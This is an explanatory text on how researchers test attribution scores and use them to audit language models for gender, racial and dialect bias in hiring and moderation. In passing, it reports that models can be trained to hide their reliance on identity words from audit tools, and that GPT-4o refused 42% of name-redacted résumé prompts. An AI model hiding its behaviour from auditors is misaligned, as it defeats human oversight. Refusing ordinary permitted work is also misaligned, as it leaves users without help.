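Nobody has a list of the words that really drove a model's decision, so researchers can only check attribution scores indirectly. The most common check, which Nguyen used, is to delete the words with the highest scores and see how much the output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two metrics turn this idea into numbers. Let r be the words with the highest scores, and f(x) the probability that the model gives its answer on the full text x. Then

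comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r contains the words that mattered, removing them should make the probability fall sharply, and keeping only them should barely lower it. A good r therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

In a hypothetical example, a website hides every comment that its classifier rates as more than 50% likely to be toxic. The classifier rates the harmless comment "My Muslim neighbor fixed my stupid car" as 62% likely to be toxic, and three attribution methods each give the highest score to a different word.

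| Top-scored word | Probability without it | Probability with only that word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Muslim | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| neighbor | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The method that picked "stupid" does best on both metrics. Testers often delete different amounts of text, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and average the results.

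The two metrics can disagree when cues overlap. For the model that rejects Emily Carter if either her name or her chess club marks her as a woman, an explanation that lists only her name gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the name alone leads to a rejection. It also gets a comprehensiveness score of 0, which is poor, because the club still leads to a rejection when the name is removed.

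Both metrics also give an advantage to methods that resemble them. For example, leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of deleting it, so it will tend to do well in a test that deletes words.

### Inputs the model never met in training

Deleting "stupid" from the comment leaves a normal sentence, but keeping only "stupid" leaves one word, and deleting half of a longer text leaves fragments. If a classifier was trained on whole comments, its training data contained few or no inputs like these, which researchers call off-distribution. A drop in the probability may therefore come partly from how unusual the remaining text is, as with leave-one-out scores.

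Replacing words instead of deleting them may not help. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that the usual replacements, such as all-zero embeddings or random tokens, are also off-distribution. Since SHAP, LIME and leave-one-out also remove words, a score and its test can share the same error, in which case a wrong score will pass the test.

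Some researchers use "soft" versions of the two metrics, which erase or keep part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) cite research that found these versions more accurate. But a partly erased embedding doesn't match any real word either, so the soft versions probably reduce the problem without removing it.

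### Data with nothing to find

Researchers can also check scores by building data for which the right answer is known. They can plant a signal, such as a word that always goes with one label, and see whether the scores identify it. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) instead used data with no signal. They generated random sequences of 20 tokens and gave each sequence a random label. One dataset contained only periods and commas. They then trained two small text models, BERT (2018) and its successor ModernBERT (2024), on 8,000 sequences per dataset, training each model ten times with different random seeds. As expected, the trained models did no better than chance.

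Kamp and colleagues applied six attribution methods to 1,000 new sequences per dataset and recorded which token got the highest score. Since position carried no information about the label, the top token should have appeared equally often in all 20 positions. They measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sequences of periods and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favored the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it favored periods over commas. On average, ModernBERT showed the same or less bias toward particular positions than BERT, but more toward particular tokens.

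Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal any of this. On a dataset of mixed punctuation marks, both were close to 0 for every method, including the plain gradient, because when a model's output hardly depends on any token, deleting the wrong token changes it as little as deleting the right one. Kamp and colleagues suggest treating values near 0 on both metrics as a warning that the model itself has learned nothing.

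Some of these preferences may come from the network itself, because even a network trained on random labels may react more to the first token than to the others. If they all did, every method would find the same preference in the same network. The methods didn't, so Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some of them add a bias of their own. Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, but the method that differed most from the rest also spread its attributions least evenly over positions, for both models on all three datasets.

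The effect was much smaller when the models had something to learn. In a second experiment, BERT and ModernBERT learned to recognize texts about causes and effects almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and the data contained every possible order of the three, so the top-scored word should have fallen equally often in each position. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal language. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP. These biases are probably most misleading when the evidence in the text is weak, which is also when a rejected applicant has most reason to ask for an explanation.

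### Better explanations for one sex than the other

Even a method that works well on average may work better for some people than for others. Dhaini and colleagues compared the quality of explanations for texts about men and women. They used six attribution methods, five models with up to 355 million parameters, and seven metrics. Four of the metrics were the ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Two measured how much the attribution scores concentrate on a few words, and one measured how much the scores change when the input is slightly altered. Most of the texts were pairs such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his."

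Out of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gap in explanation quality between the sexes. In 54.8%, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect. On the sentence pairs, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes, so equal accuracy does not guarantee equally good explanations.

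To rule out bias from the models' earlier training, Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from random starting values on only perfectly balanced sentence pairs. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant gaps, so the researchers conclude that the attribution methods contribute to these gaps.

These gaps may also come from how a model solves the task, which was to say whether each sentence in the balanced pairs was about a man or a woman. A model can do this by looking for female words and answering "male" whenever it finds none. In that case, no word in a male sentence should get a high score, and the gap correctly reflects an asymmetry in the model. This is consistent with the finding that, for a given model, the different methods often agreed on which sex had the more faithful explanations.

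The gaps were less common when sex mattered less to the task, but they did not disappear. When the models predicted reoffending from criminal records rewritten as text, 63% of the runs showed significant gaps in ordinary comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but fewer than 40% showed them in the soft versions of these metrics. Deleting whole tokens may therefore account for some of the difference. Whatever the cause, an auditor who compares the scores on a man's and a woman's résumé can't assume that they are equally reliable for both.

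### Finding biased decisions about hate speech

Scores with these flaws might still be good enough for a particular job. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether such scores help to find and reduce bias in hate speech detection. They used two collections of online comments that mention race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded slurs, because a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Two of the five models were small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on such comments. The other three were language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered yes or no to a prompt.

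For each comment, Wang and colleagues swapped the identity words for those of the other groups and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed:

unfairness = | f(x) − average of f over the swapped versions |

Suppose the comment about the car gets 0.42 with "Christian" and 0.48 with "Jewish." The average is 0.45, so the unfairness is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17, and the website would have hidden only the Muslim version. Separately, the researchers computed attribution scores with 16 variants of 11 methods and recorded each comment's largest score on any identity word. If the scores reveal bias, comments with high scores on identity words should also have high unfairness.

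For some methods, the scores did correlate with unfairness. On comments about race, the correlation for BERT was 0.62 with leave-one-out scores and 0.66 with their absolute values. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the best methods reached only 0.32, so their scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in unfairness. SHAP did badly on both models, with correlations of 0.21 for BERT and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B.

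The correlation depended heavily on how a token's gradient, which is a list of numbers, was reduced to one score. For BERT, it was 0.06 when the numbers were averaged, which lets positive and negative values cancel, and 0.50 when the score was the gradient's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). The norm shows how strongly a token affects the output but not in which direction, and the unfairness measure also ignores direction.

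Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B by gradient length and split them in half. Swapping the identity words moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 in the other half. Asking the model whether racial bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. The output was yes for only 86 of the 4,000, and the swaps had less effect on those than on the rest.

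Some of the contrast between the two halves may come from the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain of a prediction, swapping a word barely changes its probability, and the gradient of that probability is close to zero. A low score may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than a fair prediction. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than scores adjusted for their overall size, which fits this explanation. The scores would still be useful for deciding which predictions to examine first.

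### Choosing and training fairer models

The same scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared the original BERT with six versions trained by standard methods for reducing bias, and also compared four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked the candidates by their average score on identity words, then compared this ranking with the candidates' unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as a direct test, which swapped the identity words in a few hundred comments and measured the effect. For the language models, the direct test ranked the candidates perfectly.

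The swap also often took less computation. It needs one extra run of the model for each other group, while leave-one-out scores took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores fail here because reducing a model's bias also changes how it distributes its scores. A score of 0.1 then means different things in different models, although scores within one model remain comparable.

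Scores were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for high scores on identity words to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + α · average score on identity words

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. With Integrated Gradients scores and α chosen separately for each fairness measure, the gap between the racial groups in the share of toxic comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But the gap in false alarms (harmless comments marked as toxic) grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. Of the fairness gaps, the gap in missed comments shrank most reliably across methods.

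Making a classifier less sensitive to swapped identity words does not necessarily make its error rates more equal. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped, the average effect of swapping racial terms fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in missed toxic comments rose from 10 to 18 points.

Training against a score can make that score less useful for later audits. After BERT was trained to pay less attention to identity words, attention weights became much worse at finding the bias that remained, while leave-one-out scores still worked well. An auditor should therefore not rely on the score the developer trained against. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that developers can deliberately train a model to hide its reliance on identity words from these tools.

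### Faithful scores and useful scores

One might expect the most faithful methods to be the best at finding bias. Wang and colleagues tested this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, here in percentage points, and found no clear link. These are some of their results for BERT on comments about race:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with unfairness |
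|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | −2.8 | 0.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 13.2 | −0.9 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients, average | 10.7 | −0.4 | 0.45 |
| SHAP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| Gradient, length | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out, signs removed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the layers of the network, scored best on both faithfulness metrics but was only moderately good at finding bias. Leave-one-out without signs was the best at finding bias but had almost the lowest comprehensiveness of all the methods tested. Removing the signs puts words that count against the answer at the top of the ranking along with words that support it, so deleting both kinds together changes the probability little.

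Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. Faithfulness metrics depend on the ranking of all the words, while the search for bias uses only the scores of identity words. In the comment about the car, a method that ranks "stupid" first does well on comprehensiveness even if its score for "Muslim" is far off. The metrics also delete words, whereas the unfairness measure swaps them, and deleting "Muslim" has a slightly different effect (0.15) from changing the religion (0.17).

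Ease of interpretation was also a poor guide to which scores help people detect bias. In a small study with six participants and 48 comments, Wang and colleagues showed people several kinds of scores and had them rate how biased each prediction seemed. Ratings based on the scores that participants found easiest to interpret had a correlation of only 0.12 with measured unfairness, compared with 0.43 for leave-one-out scores without signs.

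### The list of identity words

All of these bias results depend on a list of identity words. Wang and colleagues took their list from earlier research and kept only comments that contained words on it. The list can be incomplete. When they computed scores for only five pronouns, "he," "his," "him," "she" and "her," but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, the scores were almost as good for finding bias. But someone must know in advance what kind of word to look for. A comment written in a dialect associated with one group, or a résumé that mentions a women's college, may contain no word on the list.

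A hospital study shows the same limit in a task unrelated to discrimination. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from doctors' notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. SHAP showed that the model relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc," which revealed decisions the doctors had already made. Cho and colleagues masked the high-scoring words that were also on a prepared list, then retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated (closer to the actual frequencies), but it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. In one example, masking removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled," and the remaining words still strongly hint at the outcome. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer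 masked words from their context.

An auditor who has a list can also swap the listed words and measure unfairness directly, without an attribution method. Attribution scores have an advantage when a swap would produce nonsense, or when a developer wants a quantity to penalize during training. For unlisted cues, an auditor could look for suspicious words among those with the highest scores, but Wang and colleagues' main experiments did not test whether that works.

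They also left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For these models, the methods attributed predictions mainly to the model's own reasoning rather than to the comment, the same difficulty that Nguyen describes for generated text. The positive results therefore apply to small and medium-sized models that answer at once. Many of the strongest current models are reasoning models, and an employer who uses one to screen résumés can't count on these findings.

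### Models trained so that their scores hold

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that attribution scores are unreliable because models aren't trained to support them. They say a faithful score must meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the score predicts, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal values. Validity means that the changed input or values are of a kind that occurred in training.

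Steerling-8B is a 2026 language model with 8 billion parameters. During its training, a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens and the model predicts the missing ones, so the mask comes to mean "no information here." Replacing "Muslim" with a mask therefore produces the kind of input Steerling-8B was trained on, which addresses the off-distribution problem. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and have no such mask token.

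Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of concepts. Madsen and colleagues labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones. Just before the output, the model rewrites its activation as a sum of labeled concepts, further concepts that it found without labels, and a remainder. The logit of each possible token is then exactly the sum of these parts:

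logit = labeled concepts + unlabeled concepts + remainder

After the final stage of training, the concepts accounted for 89% of this total, ignoring plus and minus signs. That figure includes the unlabeled concepts, so people can't necessarily understand 89% of a prediction. A language model gave the labeled concepts 3.8 out of 5 for how well they matched the words they promote.

It is hard to tell how much Steerling-8B's interpretable design reduces its performance. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Madsen and colleagues note that the models they compared it with had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so some of the gap may be unrelated to interpretability. In smaller experiments with the same data, adding the concept layer had a small effect that did not grow with scale. After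 instruction training, however, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, against 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison models all date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than the best current models.

There is less evidence about which input words mattered. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues report all concern concepts. None of them tests whether an input token's score predicts the effect of masking that token, so this remains unproven. They compute the input scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on masks and on words, but not on the blends of the two that this method also feeds it, and the impossibility theorem for complete and linear scores still applies. Masking one word and running the model again avoids both problems.

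An employer can't add these properties to a model that a supplier has already trained. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that introduced masking during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. A résumé screener would need far less training this way, although Madsen and colleagues expect the guarantees to be weaker.

A concept's score can be exact even when its label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its score would correctly predict what happens when someone strengthens or weakens the concept. But an auditor who saw "sports" listed as a reason for a rejection would not learn that the applicant's gender had played a part.

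## Proxies: inputs that reveal group membership without naming it

Ordinary words can also hint at gender, as the concept "sports" did in that example. "Chess" on Emily Carter's résumé may suggest analytical skill, but it is also a clue to gender because most tournament players are men. If "chess" gets a positive attribution score, the score alone doesn't show which of these associations raised the probability of an interview.

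### Capacity and use

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that may lead people to call an input a proxy. Proxy capacity is how well someone could infer a protected attribute from the input, and proxy use is how much the input affects the model's output. A model discriminates by proxy only if both are present.

Pitch, for example, often reveals a speaker's sex, but Ultravox made little use of it. Hedging reveals little about sex but can greatly affect a score. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models grade pairs of interview answers on a five-point scale. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one included phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps." Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. In earlier research they cite, women in job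 interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. A difference that small would hardly help anyone guess a speaker's sex, though the penalty would still fall slightly more often on women.

Many inputs also predict something an employer may legitimately want to know. Let x be an input, a the protected attribute, and y the outcome of interest, such as job performance. Then

- x predicts the group if p(a | x) differs from p(a)
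- x predicts the outcome if p(y | x) differs from p(y)
- x predicts the outcome only through the group if it does both, but p(y | x, a) = p(y | a)

The word "women's" in a club's name predicts sex but is probably a poor predictor of performance. The result of a work-sample test may predict performance and reveal little about sex. A degree from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, can predict both an applicant's race and the quality of their education.

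A car insurance example, which Weerts and colleagues take from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, illustrates the last line of the list. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so a model that isn't given a driver's sex may use part-time work to predict claims. Suppose 10% of women and 14% of men make a claim, whatever hours they work, and that women are 80% of part-time workers but 40% of full-time workers. Then 10.8% of part-time workers and 12.4% of full-time workers make a claim. Part-time work therefore predicts claims, but it adds no information about them once the driver's sex is known.

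Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where the input gets its predictive power from the protected attribute. If education increases people's vocabulary and makes some of them less religious, for example, a hiring tool that favors a large vocabulary would disadvantage religious applicants. This wouldn't count as proxy discrimination, because vocabulary predicts qualifications as a result of education, not religion. Applying this narrower definition requires knowing why an input predicts the outcome, which an attribution score can't show.

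### What a score on "Howard" leaves open

Suppose the college on a résumé is Howard, and a tester replaces it with others. These probabilities are invented.

| College on the résumé | Probability of "interview" |
|---|---|
| Howard | 0.47 |
| equally prestigious, mostly White students | 0.53 |
| less prestigious, historically Black | 0.41 |
| less prestigious, mostly White students | 0.47 |
| no college named | 0.44 |

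The positive leave-one-out score for "Howard", 0.47 − 0.44 = +0.03, combines a gain from prestige with a loss related to race. The model's output is six points lower for Howard than for an equally prestigious college with mostly White students, and six points higher than for a less prestigious historically Black college. A model that did not use race and gave every prestigious college 0.47 would produce the same score.

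A reliable test would need many historically Black colleges and many others, because any two colleges also differ in location, size and subjects taught. If the gap persisted, the tester would know that the model treats historically Black colleges differently, but not why. The model may associate these colleges with Black applicants, or its training data may mention them less often alongside large employers. Testing "chess" would similarly require hobbies that suggest as much skill but are more popular with women.

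### Dialect as a proxy

Dialect allows a cleaner comparison, because a writer can often express the same meaning in two dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its translation begins "I am so happy." They inserted each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various next words. None of the prompts mentioned race. To find out how strongly a model linked a word to the dialect, they compared the two probabilities:

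association = average of log [ p(word | African American English) / p(word | Standard American English) ]

A positive value means that the word is more likely after text in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues applied this measure to twelve models, from GPT-2 (2019) to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

The researchers started with adjectives from a series of surveys that have recorded Americans' ethnic stereotypes since 1933. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English, "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid," were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive top adjectives, such as "brilliant," although all their top adjectives for speakers of the dialect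 were negative.

When the models matched speakers with occupations, they linked the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, or jobs in music and entertainment. Occupations with a stronger link to the dialect tended to be less prestigious, and the strength of this link accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

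The models judged hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. When the crime was unspecified, they favored conviction in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and offered a choice between a life sentence and a death sentence, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. The conviction gap appeared in every model family tested, and the gap in death sentences appeared in every family except T5.

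A general bias against nonstandard writing could produce similar results, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors. They concluded that neither a bias against dialects nor one against deviations from the standard could fully explain the stereotypes. Individual features, such as "ain't" or "be" for habitual actions, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

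Larger models predicted African American English text better and showed weaker stereotypes when a prompt mentioned race, but their stereotypes about the dialect were stronger. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's direct descriptions of African Americans much more favorable than GPT-3's, but did not significantly change its associations with the dialect. The percentages don't estimate real sentencing gaps, because courts don't decide murder cases from a tweet, but they do show that dialect affected the outputs when the meaning was the same.

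### What newer models do

The effect of dialect persisted in later tests of newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short self-introductions and messages written in both dialects. The models answered yes or no to questions about each text or its author. On average, they answered "yes" to whether the person was hireable 30.5 percentage points less often for African American English. The gap was in this direction for all 19 models and statistically significant for 14.

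The gap for whether a text had a professional tone was even larger, at 77 points. Some of that may reflect a widespread convention about formal writing, though Törnberg notes that it has no linguistic basis, because the dialect has its own consistent grammar. That convention is a weaker explanation for the 18-point gap in answers about intelligence. The gap sizes are tentative because they come from only 15 constructed pairs of self-introductions. Real applicants may use fewer dialect features per sentence, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the number of features matters.

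Names had the opposite effect on hireability. In a separate experiment with biographical texts, Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with distinctively Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points, but 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected bias that auditors can easily spot, such as a lower hiring score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily," without addressing less visible cues. The experiments don't test this explanation. An employer who tested only how names affect hiring decisions would have concluded that these models slightly favored Black applicants.

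Dialect can have a stronger effect when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, and had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rate them for twelve traits from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard version scored about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher for being articulate. Putting both versions in the same prompt widened most of the gaps, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A model that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore show more bias than a test of one résumé at a time suggests.

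Stating the dialect in the side-by-side prompts widened the gaps further for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are less biased when the group is explicit. However, Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled a tweet as written in the dialect. A model may have learned to avoid negative statements about a racial group without learning to treat its dialect as equal.

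They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for some traits, such as laziness, but widened it for others, such as intelligence. The results were just as mixed when it rated tweets side by side.

Models also differ in how they continue text in African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation, even after a passage in the dialect. But when they had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63.4% of the time and Phi-4 only 40.1%. Favoring standard wording doesn't necessarily reflect a negative judgment of the writer, since standard English is probably far more common in the training data.

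### Removing the name

Employers often respond to bias by deleting names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé twelve female and twelve male first names in turn, always with the surname Sato, and had five models score the applicants from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. Deleting the name eliminated nearly all of the gap.

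In this experiment, the name was the only difference between the male and female résumés. Removing it made them identical, so any remaining gap could only be noise. The experiment confirms that the name caused the gap, but it can't show whether removing names works when other parts of a résumé reveal sex. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages still led to bias after names had been removed. Their filter also led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the prompts in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

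Deleting a name would also leave in place descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic," which affected salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also tested whether models could identify each résumé's assigned group from its full set of cues. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. White applicants may be recognizable mainly by the absence of other cues.

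### Weak cues that add up

An employer could remove or change every input that reveals group membership, but would need a rule for how much an input may reveal. Correlation is a poor guide, because an input can reveal a great deal about a few people and little about everyone else. Weerts and colleagues measured how much a person's relationship to the head of the household revealed about their sex in a census dataset. The score was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means complete information, although virtually everyone listed as "Husband" was male.

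Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes testing the most revealing value of an input instead of the average. The test flags the input if, for any value or range of values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times as common a value must be inside the group as outside it. With a fixed threshold of 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group that makes up half of all applicants, but 614 times as common inside a group that makes up 3%. Sharma therefore keeps B the same for every group and calculates the threshold T from B and π. With B = 19 and π = 0.2, T is 0.826.

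In one of Sharma's simulations, group members were concentrated in a narrow range of the input's values. They made up 91% of the most revealing tenth of the data, but the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02. The test flagged this input, which a correlation check would have missed.

But several inputs can each stay below the threshold and still reveal the group together. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to a group, and a certain hobby is five times as common among them as among everyone else. An applicant with that hobby has a probability of 0.56 of belonging to the group, well below 0.826. Now add a neighborhood and a turn of phrase that are also five times as common in the group. If the cues are otherwise unrelated, their factors multiply:

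| Cues present | Combined factor | Probability of belonging to the group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.20 |
| hobby | 5 | 0.56 |
| hobby and neighborhood | 25 | 0.86 |
| all three | 125 | 0.97 |

Any two of these cues together are enough to pass the threshold, but the test would flag none of the three. Sharma acknowledges this limit and leaves such combinations to tests that compare outcomes between groups. Weerts and colleagues give an ordinary example, a school that once admitted only boys. The school now has many female graduates, so its name alone doesn't reveal a person's sex, but the name combined with an age above a certain limit does.

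Combinations of inputs matter even more for a language model, which takes in a whole résumé instead of a short list of fields. Sharma suggests training a classifier to predict group membership from the full text and rewriting texts that reveal too much, for example into standard English, but hasn't tested this. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has patents pending on some of these methods. The test also measures only how well an input could serve as a proxy, so a flagged input may have no effect on the model and a weak proxy may have a large effect, as hedging did.

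### How much weight a proxy deserves

If an input predicts both the group and the outcome, finding that a model uses it doesn't show whether the model relies on it too much. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured this in a simulation where they had chosen every weight. A language model decided which of two patients should get priority. In the main version, twelve numbers described each patient. Eight always affected the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values tended to be higher or lower depending on the patient's group, which the prompt never mentioned.

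Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group, leaving the other eight numbers unchanged. They defined reliance as the resulting change in the probability that the model chose that patient:

reliance = p(chosen | proxy values for group 1) − p(chosen | proxy values for group 0)

For comparison, they fitted a standard Bayesian linear regression to the 80 example patients in the language model's prompt. The regression's reliance on an input showed how much weight the examples justified giving it.

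Wu and Xiao first made the proxies useless for predicting risk. The regression's average reliance on them was then zero, but average reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, while the language models' reliance hardly changed. For each point that reliance rose in the regression, it rose by an average of only 0.05 points across the first three language models. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28.

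DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence justified none and 21 points when it justified 23. A test that only changed the inputs and compared the outputs would have measured nearly the same effect in both cases, although the reliance was far too high in the first case and about right in the second.

Part of the excess came from how the values were labeled. Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy's values into four categories and labeled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary pairs of letters. Both sets of labels carried the same information, and neither helped to predict risk. With the letters, reliance fell from 26.8 to 10.1 points for Qwen and from 8.6 to −1.5 for Sonnet. Apparently the models treated a higher level as a sign of greater need. This produces a gap between groups whenever one group has higher values, even if the model has no information about the groups. A hiring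 model might do the same with a college's rank or the income level of an applicant's neighborhood.

Field names also mattered. Without example patients, Sonnet relied on the same numbers 20.7 points less when they had names such as "community health index" instead of the names of medical markers. The drop could reflect caution about social information, or the fact that a higher health index suggests lower need. With the 80 examples, Sonnet's reliance on the socially named fields rose to 18.6 points, although they still predicted nothing.

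In tests on real hospital records, Sonnet's choices barely changed when Wu and Xiao replaced patients' insurance and admission categories with values typical of the other racial group. But when they changed only the insurer, from Blue Cross to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points, although the outcome rule they had set justified a shift of 10.4.

This method depends on a trustworthy outcome to compare against. Wu and Xiao wrote the outcome rule themselves and gave their regression the rule's general form. To learn how much weight "Howard" deserves, an employer would need data on how graduates of many colleges later performed, and supervisors' ratings may themselves be biased. Accuracy can't replace such a comparison, because in one set of conditions the four models' accuracy varied by about two points while their reliance varied by nearly 17.

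### Whether race can be varied alone

Most experiments in this section change a cue and interpret the difference in output as an effect of race or sex. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether this makes sense. One practical objection is that nobody can repeat a decision with the person's race changed. This objection is much weaker for a language model, because a tester can run the model again on altered text.

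The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises another objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that the counterfactual model reduces race to outward signs, such as skin color or a name. If race is a social category, she argues, then where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them are part of what the category means, so it is a mistake to treat race as one trait that can change while everything else about a person stays the same. On this view, two résumés that differ only in the name don't isolate race, because much of what race involves is the same in both.

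The experiments on language models have this problem. Keita and colleagues added a sentence about affiliations to each résumé, because real applicants often reveal their background through the organizations they join. The sentence for White applicants mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring. An employer could reasonably value some of these activities, so Keita and colleagues don't attribute differences between the racial groups to race alone. Leaving the sentence out would have made the comparison cleaner but the résumés less realistic.

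Hofmann and colleagues also had to decide whether to control for topic, because speakers of the two dialects tend to write about different things. The researchers paired tweets with the same content in each dialect, which removes that difference. They argue that using only such pairs could underestimate the harm, because two real applicants rarely write the same text in different dialects. So they also compared unrelated tweets, and the overall results were similar.

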